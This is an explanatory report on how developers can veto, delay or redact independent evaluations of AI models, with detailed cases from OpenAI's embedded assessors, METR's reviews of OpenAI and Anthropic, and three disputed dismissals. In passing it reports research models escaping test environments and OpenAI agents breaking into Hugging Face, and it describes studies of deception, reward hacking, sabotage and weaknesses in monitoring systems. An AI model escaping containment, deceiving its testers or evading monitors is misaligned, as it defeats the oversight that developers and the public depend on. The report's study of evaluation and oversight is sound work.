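# Who may delay or block an independent evaluation of an AI model

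## What it means to block an AI evaluation, and who might want to

An independent evaluation of an AI model is a test of that model by an organisation or public body (the evaluator) outside the company that built it (the developer). The evaluator gives the model questions or staged tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and studies what it does. Some evaluations measure abilities that could cause harm, some look for bad behaviour such as lying, and some examine the developer's safety practices instead of the model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the equipment. They add that evaluators must be able to repeat their tests and keep working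 over time.

An evaluator needs, at a minimum, to be able to put many questions to the model. Where the stakes are higher, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for access to the numbers inside the model, a version without its safety guardrails, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and for interviews with staff. Evaluators also need time and computing power, and a shortage of either can change the result. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at 100 million, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator limited to fewer tokens would have reported weaker performance. The non-profit SecureBio agreed on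 five business days to test the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio cut the scope of its test. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says evaluators often need 20 business days or more.

The developer controls nearly everything on that list, which is why evaluators usually need its consent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret the results. The law has only begun to change this. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, while California's scheme of September 2026 gives qualified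 evaluators an official designation but does not require developers to use one.

The question became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Holz pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what happened. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and leading developers signed a White House accord endorsing outside review, but neither the promise nor the accord settled who would set the terms.

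### Five points at which a developer can block an evaluation

In an invented example, Fenwick, a non-profit with eight staff, wants to find out whether an unreleased model from the developer Halden can break into a company's network without human help. Halden can interfere in five decisions: whether the test happens, who runs it, what the testers may see, who decides the finding, and what Fenwick publishes.

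Halden's power at each point depends on what happens when the two sides disagree and neither gives way. If Halden has a veto, the work stops. If it has a right to delay, the work waits for a set date or event and then goes ahead over Halden's objection. If it has only influence, Halden can argue, but Fenwick can ignore it. A veto that rests on a contract, a law or a committee's rules is a blocking right.

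Halden can block the test without any contract clause, because the model runs on Halden's computers and Fenwick can't test it unless Halden opens an account for it. Halden might instead delay the test by offering an account a month after release, when it would be too late for Fenwick to inform the release decision as it had hoped. If Halden opens the account at once and merely suggests a more useful subject than network break-ins, Fenwick is still free to run the test it planned. Kalkar and colleagues find that real evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in, or commissions and pays for the work. After release, the developer has less control but can still suspend a tester's account or cap the number of questions, as AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* noted.

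Halden may also have a say in who does the evaluation. It may have the right to reject members of Fenwick's team, or it may only need three weeks for a background check, or it may say that it would prefer somebody with more experience of network security. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI has the strongest of these powers over some of its current outside assessors, and in many cases it approves each member of the team. A general rule can also exclude people. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so such a rule could exclude many of the qualified candidates.

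Once Fenwick's team starts work, Halden decides what the team may see. Suppose Halden refuses to share the version of the model without guardrails. Fenwick can still test the guarded version, but it cannot learn what the model would do if the guardrails failed, so the refusal is a veto over that part of the evaluation. Sharing that version late would be a delay. A Halden employee who sits in the room while Fenwick works does not block the evaluation but may well affect which questions the team asks, and Reuters lists such observers among the measures under discussion. Delays during an evaluation do happen. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

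Suppose the model took over three of Fenwick's ten practice networks, and Halden objects that two of the three had a flaw no real company would leave open. If the contract makes the conclusion subject to Halden's agreement, Halden can block any conclusion other than "one in ten". If the contract gives Halden fifteen days to reply, Fenwick waits and then decides. If Halden may only comment, Fenwick can keep its figure and print the objection beside it. This is close to the recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that developers be able to correct factual errors and have their responses put on the record. Practice varies even within one company. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms.

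Formal vetoes are easiest to find in the terms for publication, because companies write them down. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with evaluators. One clause gives OpenAI a veto by letting evaluators use their work in research publications only if they submit it "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Another works more like a delay, since it lifts the duty of confidentiality from most information, though not trade secrets, after two years. By then, the evaluated model will rarely be the company's newest.

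A redaction right is narrower because it lets Halden remove information from Fenwick's report but not suppress the report. How much harm that does depends on what Halden may remove and whether Fenwick may disclose the redactions. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but gives them no authority to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. It also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. By October 2026, OpenAI was describing its own practice to Reuters in similar terms, saying that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

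If an early step of an evaluation is vetoed, freedom at a later step cannot make up for it. If Fenwick never saw the unguarded model, an unrestricted right to publish only lets Fenwick report the results of a limited test. Adan and colleagues found something similar in twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access behind them were at most partially independent. The sample is small and the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, but the projects differ considerably and the result held in all of them.

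### Who might want to stop an evaluation

An interested party is anyone who gains or loses from an evaluation's result. Six kinds matter here, and they do not all want the same thing.

- The developer may fear a finding that holds up a release, or the loss of trade secrets to a rival. Outsiders find these motives hard to tell apart: a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.
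- A competitor may want to stop a comparison that its own product would lose, and to see a damaging report on its rival come out in full. Competitors also act as evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, and in *IBIB* (2026) employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, rank eleven products from other firms, several of them competitors.
- An investor has most to lose from bad news just before a sale of shares, so a delay may serve as well as a veto. Investors would normally have to act through the developer.
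- A funder can decline to pay for the next project. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors and never makes it depend on results, but Brundage and colleagues consider that rule insufficient on its own, since an evaluator may still believe that future work depends on a favourable report.
- A government that buys AI models has reason to want thorough testing. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, warns that without deeper access governments may lose the chance to vet models they procure for high-stakes uses. Yet a government that already relies on a model may prefer that nobody publish its weaknesses.
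- Evaluators can have stakes of their own. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded assessor (an evaluator working inside the developer), already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator in that position has little reason to stop the evaluation, which is paid work, and some reason to soften the finding.

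### Conflicts of interest and recusal

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a person's judgement in an evaluation, even if nobody shows that it did. Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of such a tie, either by choice or because a rule requires it.

Rules deal with these ties in three ways, with very different effects. Suppose that a committee of five at Fenwick decides which reports to publish, and one member owns shares in Halden. Under a disclosure rule, she tells the others, the report mentions her shares, and she votes as before. Readers then decide how far to discount the result. If the rules only bar her from voting, she can still attend the discussion and persuade the other four. If they exclude her altogether, she gets no drafts and attends no discussion, and the committee loses whatever she knows about Halden's models.

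*IBIB* is a case of disclosure without recusal. It openly states the commercial interest of its authors' employer and says that no vendor had a chance to reply before publication. Readers learn of the tie but have no independent check on the ranking. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding direct shares in the company under audit, but would apply only the mildest rule, disclosure, to the rest of the team. They argue that many of the people who understand these models own shares in the companies that make them, and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors.

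Some ties to a developer involve a whole organisation, so they are hard to resolve by removing one person. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) held that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a related worry about firms that test models with private question sets and have the leading developers as clients.

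### Blocking without a right to block

Informal blocking leaves no visible trace such as a clause, a rule or a refused account, unlike the powers described so far. The evaluator holds back because it expects the developer to penalise candour later, most often by refusing access next time. Removing a veto from the contract does not remove that fear as long as the developer still decides whom to invite.

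The best evidence comes from evaluators themselves. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access that OpenAI ultimately gave them. But Reuters reported that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. This admission is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on their own report, though it does not show how much the text changed. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that working with unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

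Informal pressure can also reach a developer's own staff, whom evaluators depend on for interviews. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive company information.

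## OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". He wanted them to check that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models' alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend) during training, according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

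Neither man defined the phrase. Taken literally, it would remove much of the control that a developer has over an evaluation even when it has no formal veto. An engineer who wonders why a safety test failed can normally search the company's messages, open the code and ask whoever ran the test, without negotiating each step. An outsider with the same freedom could follow a lead that the company would prefer to leave alone. Within a week, outside experts asked for firmer terms in an open letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that listed conditions for embedded evaluators, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported.

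### The four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's list included source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with engineers, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Each assessor's access depends on a scope agreed beforehand. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

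Apollo Research will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment and controls, or those of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide code, datasets and records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Apollo can also ask model checkpoints its own questions. The access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Apollo plans one report on training and another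 on the other three questions.

METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will use samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within the agreed run, access and computing resources. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour that would also cover internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". They have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

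Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December for an assessment that will mainly examine whether OpenAI's tests are good enough and broad enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), a large number of old transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. Transluce describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI covers computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce. They plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test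 results affect release decisions.

Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, has the vaguest terms. Its researchers will monitor training runs, track down unwanted behaviour and help to improve alignment. Their primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and he cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less evidence to judge them by than the other three agreements do, because Goodfire's main task is to help the engineers whose work an independent evaluator would judge.

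### Who does the work, and whom they may question

OpenAI must review and approve every Transluce employee before the pilot begins. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are ordinary reasons to turn someone away from a sensitive site, but Transluce has not said they are the only permitted reasons. It also names no appeal specifically for a rejected candidate. A rejection would not end the assessment, since Transluce could propose someone else. But the team could lose its best specialist, and a replacement would have little time to catch up in six weeks.

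OpenAI also chooses which of its employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list.

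This matters more when the assessor is looking for unknown problems than when it is testing a stated claim. To test whether a monitor detects a certain kind of cheating, for example, Apollo needs the monitor, some transcripts and perhaps one engineer to explain them. Finding a problem that nobody has mentioned requires hearing from people Apollo would not have thought to ask. Von Arx said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI's willingness to consider requests is of little use to an assessor who has never heard of a failed experiment and so cannot ask for its records.

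### Withholding, redaction and attestation

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. These grounds might cover logs that OpenAI never stored, a document that would help an attacker, or a training method that a rival could copy. OpenAI has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is harder to enforce when a document is both embarrassing and commercially valuable, because OpenAI can cite the commercial value and Apollo cannot inspect the document to check.

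Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers may learn little from a single refusal, but it would be informative if every refusal concerned the same model or the same month.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's posts, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them. Because Apollo has already seen the redacted material, it is much better placed to recognise when confidentiality is a pretext than when OpenAI never hands over a document.

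Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an assessor sees inside a developer. Transluce may say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, but no one from outside the OpenAI organisations takes part in the procedure, and Transluce does not say who prevails if it still refuses a redaction after these steps.

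A separate clause forbids Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee that oversees OpenAI's safety work will still receive the complete, unredacted findings.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish the same point independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include a section on employee discussions and attestation, so the rule probably applies to other assessors too.

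There is a sensible case for some rule of this kind, because an engineer may misremember an event or describe a system that changed a month ago. A careful assessor would want confirmation before publishing one person's account. Unusually, though, the company under assessment supplies that confirmation.

### The METR and Redwood Research pilot

The November terms seem generous compared with those of a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI gave them internal code, documentation and access to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed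 all those affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. They had agreed to publish no more than that, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

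Publishing only a short summary is easier to defend than not disclosing redactions. A detailed description of holes in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them, so it may be right to keep the long report private and publish a short one. But readers of the summary cannot tell whether a subject is missing because the evaluators found nothing or because OpenAI removed what they found. Apollo and Transluce have since secured the right to explain such gaps, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

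OpenAI had even more control over text in June, when its communications and legal team had to review and approve a post by METR (2026) about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the later agreements with Apollo and Transluce, OpenAI could ask for parts of a text to be removed, but the whole text no longer needed its approval.

### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real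 reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. In a letter published on 8 October, the three said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

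OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They wrote that, besides the violations of its information rules, a thorough investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgave mistakes made in good faith, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. The statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces, did not describe the violations, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

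Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because neither side has published evidence of what the three researchers shared with whom. Both sides also have an interest in being believed, since the researchers are defending their reputations and OpenAI its decision. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, an evaluation can suffer because the remaining employees cannot tell how much they may safely say. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of information, and that at least two of the three say the stated reason was contact with evaluators, but they do not know what those colleagues did wrong.

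The November terms give a nervous employee further reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI knows who is on the approved list, so anyone who speaks frankly to Apollo belongs to a small group of possible sources. An employee who is not on the list cannot have a substantive conversation without OpenAI learning of it. Apollo also has to tell OpenAI what it has heard in order to obtain attestation, and if only four people knew the fact, OpenAI may be able to guess who revealed it.

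Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work does not help much here, because Apollo cannot report what an employee decided not to mention. It can report only what it knows about, such as OpenAI withholding a dataset or declining an attestation. For the same reason, nobody has measured how much information the fear suppresses, and the evidence for it is mainly what the three researchers say about their former colleagues. A written rule on what staff may tell assessors, with protection for anyone who follows it, would reduce the fear without requiring OpenAI to disclose anything about the dismissals.

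### Which clauses can stop a finding

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. That comes close to saying that OpenAI has a veto, which is true under some clauses but not others.

Restrictions on scope prevent the most findings. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This was the first task Amodei had set for outside evaluators. If nobody examines a question, OpenAI has no conclusion to censor. Every project has to leave something out, especially a six-week pilot, so a narrow scope does not by itself show that OpenAI is hiding anything. METR's case is more telling, because METR proposed the wider survey and had to accept a narrower one.

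The ban on publishing results about internal models is a blocking right in the strict sense. If Transluce found that an unreleased model regularly deceived its testers, Transluce could tell the committee but not the public. This gap is serious because the models that escaped from their test environments in 2026 were research models. Transluce has not said whether it could publish such a result once OpenAI released the model. If it could, the ban would only delay publication, and the public would learn of the problem when the model reached customers.

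The attestation rule can also block a finding in some circumstances. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitoring system for a weekend while agents were running. Apollo asks for the logs, but OpenAI withholds them on security grounds and then declines to attest to the engineer's account. Without other proof, Apollo cannot publish the claim that the monitor was off. It can write that OpenAI declined an attestation and that Apollo's conclusions about internal use are therefore less certain.

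If Apollo finds the gap itself in monitoring records it already has, the attestation rule no longer applies, because Apollo has independent proof. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut the extract of those records from its report as confidential, but it cannot ask Apollo to cut the conclusion merely because it is damaging. The report would then state that the monitor was off for a weekend and that the supporting evidence is confidential, so readers would have to take more of the finding on trust.

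Withholding data can weaken Apollo's conclusion or prevent Apollo from reaching one. If OpenAI holds back one of five datasets that point the same way, the conclusion loses a little support, but if it holds back the only record of how a model behaved in internal use, Apollo may have no conclusion to publish. Researchers at Nightingale who studied the agreement argued that the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

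Apollo considers its right to describe these limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", an essential part of the agreement. Without it, a reader could easily assume that Apollo had looked and found nothing when it had been unable to look. Even with it, readers cannot tell whether a refusal protects a trade secret or OpenAI's reputation, and the right gives Apollo no way to obtain the missing evidence.

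Under these terms, OpenAI cannot generally veto what Apollo or Transluce conclude about released models from evidence they hold. It can still veto what they examine, Transluce's results on internal-only models, and employee testimony that Apollo cannot confirm elsewhere. Embedded assessors are supposed to add this kind of inside knowledge, since outsiders can already test released models through an ordinary account.

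### OpenAI's reasons and its critics' replies

AI companies fear that evaluators working in their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals, CNA reported. The fear is reasonable because METR now has staff at Anthropic as well, after Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. A researcher who had learned how OpenAI trains its models could help Anthropic without stealing a document, since a hint about which approach had failed might save months of work.

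OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz, a critic of the company, welcomed the programme as a set of worthwhile, voluntary investigations with credible partners.

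He and the dismissed researchers complain that the programme falls well short of the pledge. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why they had to after Altman's public commitment. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point, and Transluce, which has no such grievance, also says it did not receive employee-level access.

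The danger of leaks is a good reason to vet assessors, keep their work on company devices and redact training methods from public reports. It is a weaker reason for the clause that makes Apollo notify OpenAI before a serious conversation with an unlisted employee. Both people in that conversation are inside OpenAI, and a rival would learn a secret only if the assessor later published it or passed it on. Redaction already deals with publication, and the cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols could limit the danger when an assessor moves on to other work.

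Anthropic faces the same danger from the same evaluator but has chosen looser terms. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic employees may share almost everything with six METR staff except user data, legal material and details of model architecture, and the company can request redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. OpenAI might answer that it prefers to start small and widen access once the arrangements have proved secure. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will test whether it does so. Before then, Transluce's promised list of requests and refusals should show how often OpenAI said no.

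## METR's reports: from company approval to disclosed redactions

METR has assessed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers since 2023, and in its recent reports it states the terms under which it worked. In August 2025 METR needed a developer's approval for a whole report. By November 2026 it could publish its conclusions freely, but the developer removed most of the evidence behind them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it model access and free tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

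### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

In August 2025, METR evaluated whether GPT-5 or its near successors might cause a catastrophic loss of human control. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. METR described such a review in its November 2025 report on a follow-up model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The two sides informally understood that the team would look only for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone.

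Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR pointed this out and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The informal understanding was not tested, because METR concluded both times that the risk was low. If OpenAI had refused to approve an alarming conclusion based on confidential information, METR would have had no contract clause to invoke.

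Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the GPT-5 redactions in reply to a question on the forum LessWrong. According to Sato, METR had removed some details of a checklist that OpenAI filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions.

The checklist covered facts that METR could not test, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in ways that would lead it to hide its reasoning. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence in its measurements, but they were still OpenAI's own claims. In the November report, METR summarised five groups of assurances from OpenAI and said it had assumed they were true without verifying any of them.

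One of those assurances supported METR's forecast. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR used past trends to project a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026, and it adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. Readers can follow that projection, but they cannot see the confidential information from OpenAI that helped persuade METR that 20 hours was high enough.

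### Reviewing Anthropic's own redactions

METR began in a different role with Anthropic, giving an outside opinion on the company's own risk report. In that 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report with and without redactions, received an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees.

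Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic planned to make. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were convincing, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small and on balance justified. Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, and METR vouched that the rest of the text was intact.

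Anthropic had redacted its explanation of how it knew that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR asked for one improvement, a summary of this explanation. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, along with some details about Opus 4.1. METR called these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. Readers still couldn't see the estimate, but they now knew that the argument relied on it.

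The review went through several drafts. An earlier one contained 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms, and the published one contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but the public saw a milder review than Anthropic had first received. METR disclosed the change in a footnote. In March 2026, METR (2026) went further by publishing two versions of its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between them.

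It did so again in May, when it had more to criticise. METR (2026) said Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR recommended that readers use its original review, written before Anthropic promised corrections.

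METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had done so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The May review shows that METR could publish serious criticism of a developer's reasoning, but because METR accepted the developer's conclusion, it is unclear from the review what would have happened if METR had rejected that too.

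The right to comment on redactions does not cover material that was never in the document, so a developer can avoid a dispute over redactions by leaving sensitive material out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, yet Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal tests. Anthropic had summarised this evidence instead of printing it with parts blacked out, and METR did not review whether it was right to leave out the details.

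### A report without approval, and a step back

Early in 2026 METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. None of the four had the right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made only minor edits in response.

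Each company could also redact any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. This amounts to a veto over its own inclusion, and readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

METR also acknowledged informal pressure from its need for good relationships with companies, which had affected how readily it objected to redactions. It had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, but it stood by its conclusions.

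In June, OpenAI again had the power of approval over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR repeated its 2025 warning almost word for word. In the summer pilot with Redwood Research, METR could not disclose redactions independently. METR's freedom in 2026 therefore depended on what it had negotiated for each project.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This matters because AI that helps build better AI could bring dangerous abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for.

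METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models; figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents; and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. It also held about fifteen interviews and met frequently with two of Anthropic's leading specialists on the subject. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information, according to the report as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

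METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists its redaction terms at the top. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing their contents.

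METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this.

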